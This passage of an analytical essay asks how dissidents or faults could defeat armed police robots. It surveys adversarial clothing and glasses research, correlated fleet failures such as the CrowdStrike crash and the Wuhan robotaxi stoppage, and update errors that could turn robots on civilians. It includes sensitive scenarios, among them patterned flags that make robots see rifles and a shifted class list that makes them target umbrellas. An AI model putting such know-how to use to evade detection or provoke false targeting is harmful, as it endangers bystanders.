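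In practice the delay may be much longer, because people who believe nobody can reach a system have little reason to hurry. The manufacturer may also learn of faults late if the robots cannot send it crash reports. A flaw in an isolated force could therefore last for years. An exile could do little with it, but a disaffected technician might have access and could wait for the right moment.

### Why an exploit may work only once

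If an attacker stops 2,000 robots at once, the ruler will know that something is wrong. His engineers will collect the robots' records, look for the file or message that arrived just before the robots stopped, and work out which flaw it used. Once they have patched every robot, the exploit will no longer work on any of them.

Spies can make an exploit last longer by using it quietly. Kutscher reports that the median spying operation went undetected for 122 days, and that intruders who used the BRICKSTORM program stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. They often hid in routers and similar devices, which usually cannot run security software. A dissident who only wanted to read the police's orders could use an exploit quietly too, but one who wanted to stop the police would have to do something that everybody would notice.

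The evidence that using an exploit makes it useless is less clear than this reasoning suggests. When Ablon and Bogart asked exploit developers why their exploits had stopped working, none thought a customer's use had exposed one. Most blamed changes to the code, and some blamed other researchers who had found the flaw. But developers seldom learn what their customers do with an exploit. Many of those customers were probably intelligence agencies, which have good reason to be discreet, so the answers are weak evidence of whether a flaw would stay usable after an attack that stopped a city's police in the middle of the day.

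An exploit also keeps working until the engineers find the flaw and repair it. If they restart the robots before they understand the cause, the dissident can stop the robots again the same afternoon. She might keep them down for days if the attack wiped the records the engineers needed to find the flaw or broke the program that installs repairs.

After that she would need a new flaw. By the earlier estimate, the regime's opponents would need twenty attempts for about an even chance of success. If each attempt uses up a flaw and they find a new one every two years, twenty attempts would take about forty years. A foreign intelligence service can keep several flaws in reserve, and whoever built Stuxnet had enough zero-days to use four in one operation.

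A dissident who knows of only one flaw also cannot safely test it on the ruler's robots. If she tries the exploit on a police robot, the robot may record the attempt and send the evidence to the engineers. She can practise on a robot of her own if the model is on sale, but hers may have older software or different settings. So she may not find out whether the exploit works on the ruler's robots until the day she needs it.

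## Can people fool the machines' eyes without hacking them?

A person can sometimes fool a camera's software by wearing a printed shirt or patterned glasses. This is a physical adversarial attack, which uses a printed pattern, garment or object to make an image-recognition model err. The attack works through the camera and needs no password or network connection, so a ruler cannot prevent it by cutting his robots off from public networks.

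### Why a pattern can hide a person

A person detector is a model that draws boxes around the people in a picture. YOLOv2, which several early experiments used, divides the picture into a grid and proposes five boxes for each square. It scores how likely each box is to contain an object, and then how likely that object is to be of each kind, such as a person. The software reports a person if the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen.

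A detector learns from thousands of labelled pictures which visual features tend to go with people. In a much simplified example, a head adds 3 points, arms add 2 and legs add 2, and the detector reports a person at 5 points or more. An ordinary shirt makes little difference. If a shirt with an unusual pattern takes away 4 points, the total falls from 7 to 3 and the detector reports nobody, although anyone looking at the picture would still see a person.

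Researchers find these patterns by computer, adjusting an image step by step to lower the detector's score. This is easiest in a white-box attack, where they have a copy of the model and can calculate the effect of each change. In a black-box attack, they don't know the model's inner workings, so they have to work from its outputs or develop the pattern on a different model.

Face recognition has the same weakness. A typical system calculates a probability for each person it can recognize and picks the person with the highest one. A pattern can lower the probability for the right person or raise it for someone else.

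An attack transfers if a pattern made to fool one model also fools another. Dissidents who could not get a copy of the ruler's model would need their attacks to transfer. Transfer probably happens because separately built models often learn from the same public pictures and rely on similar features, much as language models from different companies pick the same wrong answers.

### The first glasses, patches and T-shirts

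The best-known early experiment appeared in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), in which Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues described glasses with patterned frames that misled face recognition. They had full knowledge of the models they attacked. When they added the frames to photographs digitally, the systems never recognised the wearer. Three of the researchers then printed the frames and wore them in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. The systems failed to recognise the wearers in 80 to 100 per cent of the photographs.

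Passing for a particular person was harder. In four of six attempts, the frames worked in at least 87 per cent of photographs, and a 41-year-old man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich. In the other two, they worked in about 16 per cent, and never when the system required a fairly high confidence score to name anyone. One system knew only ten people and the other 143, so the results are weak evidence of how the frames would work against a police database with millions of faces.

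Three years later, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, tried to hide the whole person from the detector YOLOv2 with a pattern about 40 centimetres square. In digital tests, YOLOv2 found only 26 per cent of the people it had found without the pattern, compared with 87 per cent when the square contained random noise. They also filmed people holding a printed version and thought it worked "quite well", but gave no success rate. The pattern had to be in the right position, and it did not work well against Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. Another version came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Thys and colleagues noted that this version would work less well against models not trained to recognise teddy bears.

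Unlike flat cardboard, a shirt creases as its wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, designed a pattern that allowed for this. It hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 74 per cent of video frames in digital tests and 57 per cent in physical ones, compared with only 18 per cent for the earlier cardboard pattern printed on a T-shirt. The new shirt worked better indoors (64 per cent) than outdoors (47 per cent). It was reliable only when the wearer was within about four metres of the camera and turned no more than 20 degrees away from it. In digital tests, a shirt designed for one detector hid its wearer from another only 10 to 13 per cent of the time. A protester using the shirt would have had to know which detector the police had, stand close to the camera and face it almost directly.

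### What newer clothing can do

Since then, researchers have covered whole garments with the pattern so that some of it faces the camera from any side. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) proposed this approach in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*. Recent results are much stronger. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) filmed two people turning on the spot in patterned shirts and trousers. Faster R-CNN, the detector they had used to design the clothes, missed the wearers in 96 per cent of images.

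*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing that looks like ordinary camouflage. In physical tests, the clothing hid the wearer more than 90 per cent of the time from most angles, while real camouflage had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of distance only digitally, and success fell from 96 per cent at three metres to 61 per cent at nine. They also tested the 2019 cardboard pattern digitally on a newer detector, YOLOv5, and it did no better than random camouflage, so a pattern may stop working when detectors are updated.

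Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the most varied physical test, described in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*. They tested adversarial clothing against detectors that use ordinary cameras, thermal cameras or both. Five volunteers appeared in 116 videos, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, at every angle and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. On average, the clothing hid its wearer 99.6 per cent of the time in digital tests and 71 per cent in physical ones. But the detectors also missed people in ordinary clothes about 14 per cent of the time in the physical tests, so the clothing accounts for only part of the 71 per cent.

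Other patterns lose far more of their effect when they are printed. For example, the patches tested in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) cut one detector's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55 digitally, but only to 0.88 once printed. Physical tests also cover only a limited set of photographs. *AdvScene* (2026) tries to fill this gap by testing one fixed patch in a digital reconstruction of a real scene while changing the view in controlled ways.

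Designs made to fool one detector have become better at fooling others, but the results remain erratic. When Zhu and colleagues designed clothing for one detector and tested it digitally on four unfamiliar ones, it hid the wearer between 42 and 97 per cent of the time. Clothing designed for several detectors at once raised the range to between 76 and 99 per cent. But three of the single-detector designs worked 1 per cent of the time or less against YOLOv11. For faces, *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) demonstrates a printed patch that works without knowledge of the model, though only in a controlled setting. A dissident who has never seen the ruler's model might therefore have a shirt that works very well or not at all, and may not find out which until she relies on it.

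A robot also sees her more than once. If the shirt hides her in 71 per cent of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance that it hides her in ten frames in a row is only about 3 per cent. The real chance should be higher, because neighbouring frames are very similar and a shirt that works in one will probably work in the next. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) evaluates clothing over whole video clips instead of single frames, and reports success rates of roughly 60 to 86 per cent in physical tests with 200 clips.

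### How a ruler could respond

The ruler's engineers can retrain the detector. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Faster R-CNN trained partly on pictures with small changes designed to mislead it, a method called adversarial training. In physical tests, clothes designed for the ordinary detector fooled it 96 per cent of the time but fooled the retrained version only 5 per cent of the time. The researchers then designed new clothes for the retrained detector, and these succeeded 77 per cent of the time. Another set, designed for three versions of the detector at once, succeeded at least 65 per cent of the time against each of the nine defences they tried.

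Neither attackers nor defenders seem to gain a lasting advantage, but the researchers had copies of the detectors they were attacking. Dissidents would need a new copy after every retraining, or would have to rely on attacks designed for one detector also working on another. A ruler who kept his model secret and retrained it every month would probably stay ahead of them. Retraining might make the detector less accurate, since Zhang and colleagues report that the retrained detector was worse at finding small objects, which would include people far away.

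He could also add other sensors. Tests by Zhu and colleagues showed that a thermal camera helps less than one might expect. A depth sensor measures the distance to each part of a scene, so it detects a person's shape, which a flat print does not change. None of these clothing experiments included a depth sensor, but one would probably register a person-sized object even if the camera model found nobody. Gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk, would make patterned glasses much less useful. But a gait system usually has to detect a person before it can analyze their walk, so clothing that defeats the detector might also defeat the gait system.

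Hiding from a person detector and hiding from face recognition also take different disguises. A patterned shirt might defeat the first and glasses the second, but neither would hide the wearer from both. A simple mask may be enough to hide a face where masks are legal, but Hong Kong's government banned face coverings at public gatherings in October 2019, during mass protests. Such a ban would not obviously cover a patterned shirt, though a ruler who learned about the shirts could ban them as well.

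The pattern may also expose its wearer. Sharif and colleagues wanted glasses that looked natural because heavy make-up, which can also defeat face recognition, may attract bystanders and the police. They also wanted wearers to be able to blame any recognition failure on chance. A protester stopped at a checkpoint in a shirt known to fool robots has no such excuse, and in a police state owning such a shirt could be more dangerous than appearing on camera.

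Software can look for suspicious patterns too. Some defences search a picture for adversarial patches to blank out, and the police could use the same idea to pick out wearers. This does not yet work well on clothing. In the physical tests by Zhang and colleagues, a model trained to find patches made no difference to the success rate. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that most defences help only slightly against natural-looking patterns. But it is much easier to find a pattern the police already have than to find every possible one. Once they have confiscated a few shirts, they can train a model to recognise that design as they would a football strip.

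### One working pattern for a whole city

If all 2,000 robots in the imagined city use the same detector, they all have the same blind spot, and a dissident can cross the city in one shirt with a pattern that works. If the city had three makes of robot, and her shirt had an independent 70 per cent chance of getting her past each make, she would have only about a 34 per cent chance of getting past one of each.

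A shirt may also stay useful longer than an exploit that stops the robots, because a robot that fails to detect someone raises no alarm. The ruler may not learn about the pattern until an officer watches the video or arrests someone wearing it. After that, one retrained model can make every copy of the shirt useless on the same day.

Until then, the shirt could help someone carry a message, reach a meeting or get close enough to a charging station to tamper with a robot. It would do much less for a mass protest. If 1,000 people marched in clothing that worked as well as the clothing in Zhu and colleagues' physical tests, the detectors would find about 290 of them in a typical frame, compared with about 860 in ordinary clothes. A group of 290 is still clearly a demonstration, and a human operator watching the video would see all 1,000.

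The robots would also keep working. They could block a road, guard a ministry or follow an order to clear a square even if they failed to detect some of the people in it. A software flaw can stop the whole force, but a pattern only affects how robots perceive the people wearing it. As a check on tyranny, it would mainly help those people hide rather than stop the force from following orders.

Hiding from robots can also be dangerous. A patrol car may use a person detector to avoid running people over, and an armed robot may use one to hold its fire when bystanders are close. If a protester wears a shirt that hides her from cameras to avoid arrest, these detectors could miss her too, and the car or robot could kill her.

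### Making a machine see a threat

A pattern could also make robots detect something that is not there. There is less evidence for this, because most researchers have concentrated on hiding people. In the digital tests by Wang and colleagues, one rival pattern, repeated across the clothing, caused so many false detections that fewer than one in ten detections of a person were correct. Some of the false detections may have been badly placed boxes around the wearer rather than detections of people who were not there.

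The teddy bear pattern, and the glasses that made a face recognition system identify a man as Milla Jovovich, show that a pattern can also push a model towards a particular wrong answer. None of these experiments tested whether a pattern could make an unarmed person look armed. But detectors learn to recognise guns and teddy bears in much the same way, so it can probably be done.

Someone who wanted a massacre could then go to a demonstration and hand out free flags or umbrellas printed with a pattern that the robots mistake for rifles. The people carrying them would not know this, and human officers would see only a patterned flag or umbrella. The pattern would misdirect the robots without anyone touching their software.

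Patterned glasses could put other people in danger too. Face recognition may mistake the wearer for somebody else, and the police may then visit that person. Sharif and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could confuse the police by making cameras in distant places identify her at the same time. A government agent could use the same method to make it look as if an opponent was at the scene of a crime.

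A pattern that causes a false alarm does not have to work as often as one that hides someone. To stay hidden, a dissident has to fool nearly every robot in nearly every frame. If a robot acts on a single frame, a pattern that looks like a gun in 1 per cent of frames has about a 63 per cent chance of triggering the robot within 100 independent frames.

The owner can reduce this danger by making the robot wait until it detects a gun in three frames in a row. The chance that the same pattern fools the robot in any three given frames is then one in a million, although a better pattern might fool it in many frames in succession. But using the same rule to detect people makes the robot easier to hide from. Someone whose shirt hides her in 71 per cent of frames would be detected in three given frames in a row only about 2 per cent of the time. A ruler who fears missing a dissident more than shooting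 a bystander will want his robots to react to the first frame, which makes them easier to turn on a crowd with printed cloth.

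## Could one faulty update turn a whole force on civilians?

A faulty update reaches every robot that installs it, while a patterned flag can mislead only the robots whose cameras see it. No update is known to have turned a fleet of armed machines on civilians, partly because no city has such a fleet. But machines in several unarmed fleets have failed together, and in nearly every case they simply stopped.

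### How much harm a failing weapon can do

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argues that an army should consider how much harm all its weapons of one type could do if they failed together, because identical weapons share their flaws while people's errors vary.

Scharre defines damage potential as the harm a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it. It depends on several factors, which apply to an armed patrol robot as follows.

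| Factor | For an armed patrol robot |
|---|---|
| Inherent hazard | A rifle is more dangerous than a Taser, and a crowded street more dangerous than an empty warehouse |
| Time until someone corrects the failure | Seconds if an officer is watching that robot, much longer if one officer watches fifty |
| Speed | How quickly it can pick a target, fire and pick another |
| Magazine depth | How many rounds it carries |
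| Geographic reach | How far it can travel before someone stops it |
| Units of the same type in use | 2,000 in the imagined city |

Suppose each faulty robot fires at a wrong person once every ten minutes on average and carries 20 rounds. If someone stops all 2,000 robots after five minutes, they will have fired at about 1,000 people. If nobody can stop them, they will fire at up to 40,000 before running out of ammunition. The real number would be lower because people would run away. Still, the time it takes to stop the robots matters as much as how many there are.

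Human approval also changes the result. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy circles for more than two and a half hours over a wide area and picks its own target. If both had the same recognition error, the Harpy would have far more time to find and attack the wrong target. An operator who saw a HARM miss could decide not to fire another, but might not be able to recall Harpies already in the air.

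Scharre cites estimates that even very rigorous testing leaves between 0.1 and 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a program as long as the F-35 fighter's, which has more than 20 million lines, would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most of them would be harmless, but nobody could be sure which ones.

### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that used its software. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then the file had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate.

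CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing value. The company's software looks for signs of an attack by comparing activity on a computer with patterns that CrowdStrike sends out. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the code that used it supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because the 21st field of every such pattern held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never looked up the missing value.

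One of the July patterns used the 21st field, so the software looked for the 21st item in a list of 20. It read whatever was in memory after the end of the list and crashed. Because the software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the mistake. It ran automated tests on the new type of pattern, but all of them used a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate program checked each file before release, but it was built on the assumption that the software would receive 21 values, so it approved this one. Several earlier files had worked without trouble. CrowdStrike also released the faulty file without a staged rollout, a step it has since introduced for such files.

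A robot force could have a similar flaw for months before anything triggered it. The file that triggered CrowdStrike's flaw contained what the company calls configuration data, meaning settings that the existing software reads, rather than a new program. Microsoft's certification scheme tests each new version of the software with the files current at the time, so later files can reach customers without certification. A government could likewise spend a year certifying its robots' software and then change the robots' behavior overnight with a new settings file.

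By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99 per cent of the affected company's usual number of Windows computers were online again.

### Robotaxis that stopped in the road

The closest precedent on public streets is from Wuhan, China. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of the road. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* quotes a traffic officer's figure of at least 100 cars. The police reported no injuries. Local media said some passengers spent nearly two hours inside. The doors opened, but some people were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The Next Web (2026) called this a "correlated failure", in which every vehicle fails in the same way, at the same time and for the same reason.

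It is not clear that every vehicle failed. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, while the Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao Headline (2026) puts it at about 400. A hundred stalled cars would be a quarter of the smaller figure and less than a tenth of the larger. If the rest kept driving, something besides the shared software must have determined which cars stopped.

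The police blamed a "system failure". A commentary on the Chinese site iFeng (2026) says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a built-in rule to stop where they were. It also says that several other vehicles ran into the back of stationary robotaxis. The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports instead that a preliminary investigation found that Baidu engineers had, without authorisation, ordered moving cars to stop to collect data.

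Neither explanation has official confirmation. In July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. In September, the trade site FintecDaily (2026) reported that Baidu still had not disclosed them, although a city official had promised in April that the findings would be public.

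If the cars stopped because they lost their connection, they worked as designed. If they stopped because engineers told them to, they carried out a valid command that nobody should have sent, and no hacker or software flaw was needed. The second possibility is more worrying for an armed force, because someone with the same access could order it to do something other than stop.

In the San Francisco stoppage of December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across the city, and robotaxis from Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Fortune (2026). Many of the cars met the same unusual situation at once, as the imagined city's robots did when they met umbrellas on the first wet day, and no bad file was involved.

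Scharre describes how eight American F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, were crossing the international date line when all their onboard computers shut down. The air force nearly lost the aircraft. The date line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software. More cautious updating might have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, but it would not have helped in San Francisco or over the Pacific.

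The Wuhan fleet stayed off the road for more than three months, probably much longer than it would have taken to fix any technical fault. China suspended new robotaxi licences in April and finished a safety review of the whole industry in late June. Residents began seeing Baidu's cars on the streets again in July, some with safety drivers. A ruler who depended on his robots to stay in power would probably restart them as soon as they worked, even if no one knew why they had stopped.

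### Why machines usually stop

Nearly all of these failures were stoppages, for good reasons. A damaged program is more likely to crash than to carry out a complicated task correctly. A robot has to see, move and aim properly to shoot somebody, and software that cannot read its own settings probably cannot do that. Designers also build many machines to stop when something goes wrong, which is usually the safest thing for a taxi to do.

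The machines in the CrowdStrike and robotaxi cases were also unarmed, so the cases are good evidence that fleets can fail together but weak evidence about what an armed fleet would do. A robot that stopped with a loaded weapon could be a danger even if it never fired. Scharre mentions a comparison between a weapon that no longer responds to commands and a mad guard dog. The police might have to close the street around each stopped robot until a technician arrived.

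Machines also make mistakes while they are working. According to Fortune, a Waymo car drove into an active crime scene in Los Angeles in December 2025 and could not follow an officer's directions to leave. Another drove past police cars at a crime scene in Atlanta in February 2026. A month later, one blocked ambulances in Austin during a shooting. These errors happened on different days, but they may all come from the same difficulty in recognising an emergency. If so, a single event that filled a city with police cars could cause many cars to make the same mistake at once.

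### Military software that has killed the wrong people

Armed systems have already killed people because of software errors or poor design. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as a missile. An electronic system that should have identified the plane as friendly also failed, and the Patriot's operators, who had about a minute to decide, approved the shot, killing the plane's two crew members. About a week later, a Patriot system displayed a missile that did not exist. An operator made the launchers ready, apparently not realising that they would then fire automatically, and a Patriot missile hit an American fighter, killing its pilot.

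Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that the causes of such accidents often go back many years. Many researchers use normal accidents theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts affect one another too quickly for people to step in. Others argue that experienced, well-run organisations can largely prevent them. Ding objects that both sides focus on what happens after an army starts using a system and neglect how it was bought and built.

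Military software has usually been built in a fixed sequence of requirements, design, development and testing, known as the waterfall model. Soldiers try the system near the end, when it is too expensive to change much. Ding says this leads to confusing controls, leaves some dangers undiscovered and makes the ones testers find hard to fix. He cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90 per cent of decisions affecting safety were made while the system was still a concept.

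In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer tracked missiles less accurately the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a fix, but did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

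Three years earlier, the American warship *Vincennes* had shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Aegis did not display how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served in combat on ships with similar systems, had argued unsuccessfully for such a display in the 1970s.

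A robot manufacturer could make an assumption like those behind the Dhahran failure, for example that the police will restart every robot overnight. If the police had no time to do so during a riot, all 2,000 robots might become less accurate by the third day.

Ding wants armed forces to develop software in shorter cycles, with soldiers involved from the start. This would probably catch more mistakes but would also mean more updates, and each one could send a bad file to the whole force. Refusing to update is also risky, since an urgent repair might have saved the soldiers at Dhahran.

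Ding's cases are all American, and people were involved in the fatal decisions. The cases show that badly designed software can contribute to killing the wrong people, but the errors mostly affected one ship or battery at a time. The CrowdStrike and Wuhan failures affected many machines at once, but none of those machines was armed. There is no confirmed case of a fault causing many armed machines to attack the wrong people at once.

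### How an update could cause shootings

An update that made robots shoot civilians would have to leave most of their software working. It would load normally and pass the usual checks, but some of its contents would be wrong.

A change to the target categories could turn a whole force on civilians. Recognition models often give each kind of object a number, and a separate list records what each number means. Suppose umbrellas are number 11 and rifles are number 12, and the robots may fire at anyone holding object 12. An engineer adds crutches near the top of the list, which raises the number of every later object by one. Umbrellas are now number 12, and because nobody has changed the firing rule, the robots start shooting at people holding umbrellas.

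This resembles the CrowdStrike mistake because two parts of the system treat the same list differently. But nothing crashes here, since 12 is still a valid number. Any test that included a person with an umbrella would reveal the error. CrowdStrike's tests could have revealed its error just as easily if one had used a non-wildcard value in the 21st field.

An even simpler fault would be a firing threshold set too low. Suppose robots may fire only if their model is at least 99 per cent confident that it can see a gun. An engineer enters 0.99, thinking the threshold is a fraction, but the system reads it as a percentage, so the robots will now fire when the model is as little as 0.99 per cent confident.

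The size of the force makes such an error much worse. If each of the 2,000 robots checks 500 people an hour, the force makes a million checks an hour. Suppose that with the right threshold, the robots mistake an unarmed person for an armed one once in a billion checks, or about once in six weeks of continuous patrols. If the wrong threshold raises the error rate to one in 10,000, they will make 100 mistakes an hour.

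An update could also contain the wrong list of wanted people. Suppose the robots have orders to use force against wanted people who run away, and a clerk sends them a list of 5,000 witnesses instead of suspects. The robots might identify every witness correctly and still use force against those who run. Human officers given the same list would make wrongful arrests, but somebody would probably call headquarters after a few witnesses explained who they were. This mistake would endanger only the people on the list and anyone nearby, whereas a lower threshold could endanger anybody.

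### If an intruder sends the update

An intruder in the update channel could make any of these changes on purpose, and could delay their effect until the day of a large demonstration so that tests and early patrols would not reveal the problem. If the update also blocked later ones, the owner's engineers could not send a fix. An accidental fault would probably take effect as soon as the robots installed the update, which might be when the streets were nearly empty.

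There is some evidence that intruders can control machines as well as crash them. Scharre recounts that in 2015 two hackers showed they could remotely control the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road. The flaw in Unitree's robots also allowed a complete takeover.

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper, that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. They are mainly concerned with ordinary robots in the United States, such as household humanoids, delivery vehicles and drones. In one scenario, an attacker uses hijacked robots, vehicles and drones to carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, an area where about a million people live or work. Other vehicles block the roads to stop emergency services from getting through.

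The worst scenarios that Vermeer and colleagues describe depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. An attacker would need something like AGI to make many kinds of robots carry out complicated tasks they weren't built for. Vermeer and colleagues note that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. They also think that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks if people followed them.

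Armed police robots would be easier to misuse than household robots in one respect. They would already have weapons and be able to find, follow and shoot people, so an intruder would only have to change their targets and would not need AGI to teach them how to attack. But a government would probably protect armed robots better than a family protects its robot, and would notice sooner if something went wrong.

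Vermeer and colleagues suggest making robots more specialised, so that a hijacker could do less with each one. This would help less with a robot built to use force than with one that cleans floors. They also recommend banning some combinations of capabilities if the risk is too great. A city could, for example, keep guns off any robot that can receive updates remotely, though it would then have to send technicians to repair the armed ones.

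### Fewer mistakes on average, but all at once

The main reply to Scharre is that robots might make fewer mistakes than people. A robot does not panic, get tired or fear for its life, so it can wait longer before it shoots. Scharre accepts that automation has made flying safer and that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one a person controls. But he argues that a rare failure could still be catastrophic if it affected every weapon at once.

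Suppose the imagined city's 2,000 human officers wrongly shoot ten people a year. Robots replace them and wrongly shoot only two people a year in isolated mistakes, but each year there is also a 0.5 per cent chance of a common failure in which they shoot 1,000. That risk adds an average of five people a year, so the robots wrongly shoot seven a year on average and are still safer than the officers by that measure.

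Over 30 years, the officers would shoot about 300 people and the robots an average of 210. But there is about a 14 per cent chance of at least one common failure, in which case the robots would shoot more than 1,000 people. If there is none, which has about an 86 per cent chance, they would shoot about 60.

Someone who cares only about the average number of victims should choose the robots. One reason to give the worst case more weight is that hospitals cannot treat 1,000 gunshot victims who arrive in the same hour. Another is that police can look for the cause of an isolated mistake before it happens again, while most of the harm from a shared failure may be done before anyone understands it. Still, a city that rejected the robots for these reasons would accept an average of three extra victims a year.

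The choice is harder because the city would not know the chance of a common failure. In this example the robots are safer on average only if that chance is below 0.8 per cent a year. If it were 2 per cent, they would shoot an average of 22 people a year, more than twice as many as the officers. Ten years without a common failure would not establish that the chance is low enough, as the beta-factor model shows. Isolated mistakes are much easier to count, so a manufacturer could honestly report that its robots had made far fewer mistakes than people and still know very little about the larger danger of a common failure.

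A low error rate can also be misleading because robots make so many decisions. In the 2003 invasion, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the 60 Patriot batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. They shot down two, but they fired so seldom that, by Scharre's count, those two made up 18 per cent of their 11 engagements. Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements because he includes a case in which a fighter pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. A city would need to know what share of a robot's shots hit the wrong people, as well as how often it misidentifies the people it looks at.

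Soldiers have massacred civilians under orders, and an average of ten wrongful shootings a year leaves out those massacres. But robots would follow such orders too, perhaps more reliably, so replacing soldiers with robots would not remove this danger and would add the danger of a massacre that nobody ordered.

A larger force makes the worst case larger, but it does not change which side is safer on average. If a country had 200,000 robots with the same error rates, a shared failure lasting five minutes would hit about 100,000 people instead of 1,000. The country could reduce that number without knowing how likely the failure was, for example by giving most of the robots Tasers or no weapons.

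## What happens to a person whom every machine gets wrong?

A shared flaw can harm people even when the force is working normally, with no crash or hack. Suppose the imagined city's robots check faces in the street, and their recognition model mistakes a nurse for a wanted woman. Every robot the nurse passes on her way to work will make the same mistake, and will do so again the next morning.

### Five checkpoints

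Suppose residents pass five checkpoints on the way to work, and each checkpoint wrongly stops 1 per cent of innocent people. If the checkpoints err independently, the chance that at least one stops an innocent resident is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9 per cent. The chance that all five stop her is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. If the checkpoints share one model and compare the same image of each resident with the same wanted list, they always agree, so they stop the same 1 per cent of innocent residents all five times and never stop the rest.

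In a city with a million innocent commuters, one morning would look like this.

| | Independent errors | One shared model and the same image |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful stops | About 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People stopped at least once | About 49,000 | 10,000 |
| People stopped five times | Almost certainly none | 10,000 |

A manufacturer that tested one checkpoint at a time would find the same 1 per cent error rate in both cities, but residents would notice a large difference. With independent errors, everyone would be wrongly stopped about 12 times over 250 working days, including judges, journalists and the ruler's own officials. With the shared model, 10,000 people would be wrongly stopped 1,250 times each and nobody else would be, so far fewer people would have a reason to complain.

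Real checkpoints would fall between these extremes because light, angle and distance change from one camera to the next. A shadow might cause a single mistake, but the nurse's close resemblance to the woman on the wanted list could keep causing mistakes for years.

### Why everyone might buy the same model

A city's police, railway and border guards might all end up with the same model without anyone planning it, because each would want the most accurate one on sale. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that such choices can leave the buyers worse off. They imagine two firms that each want to hire one person. Each can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but gives every buyer the same list. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest candidate still available on its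 list.

A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. There are three candidates, two good and one bad. Each firm's manager ranks the bad candidate first 30 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and last 40 per cent. The algorithm ranks him first only 10 per cent of the time, second 56 per cent and last 34 per cent. (The order of the two good candidates is random.)

| What the firms use | Chance of hiring a good candidate |
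|---|---|
| Both use their own managers | 69% each |
| One buys the algorithm | 82% for the buyer, 65% for the other |
| Both buy the algorithm | 67% each |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both buy it, and both end up slightly worse off than before. If both use it, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, who is the bad candidate 56 per cent of the time. A manager judging separately would avoid some of those mistakes.

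Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that produces this result. The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. The loss can occur without any unusual event, whereas most warnings about monoculture concern a sudden shock.

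The loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much overall welfare a similar hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to it. Checkpoints also don't compete for suspects as firms compete for staff, so the theorem does not show that a police force with one model would catch fewer criminals. But agencies have much the same incentive as firms. Each can measure a model's accuracy, and none bears the loss of the second opinion that disappears when they all choose the same model.

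### How often every system fails the same person

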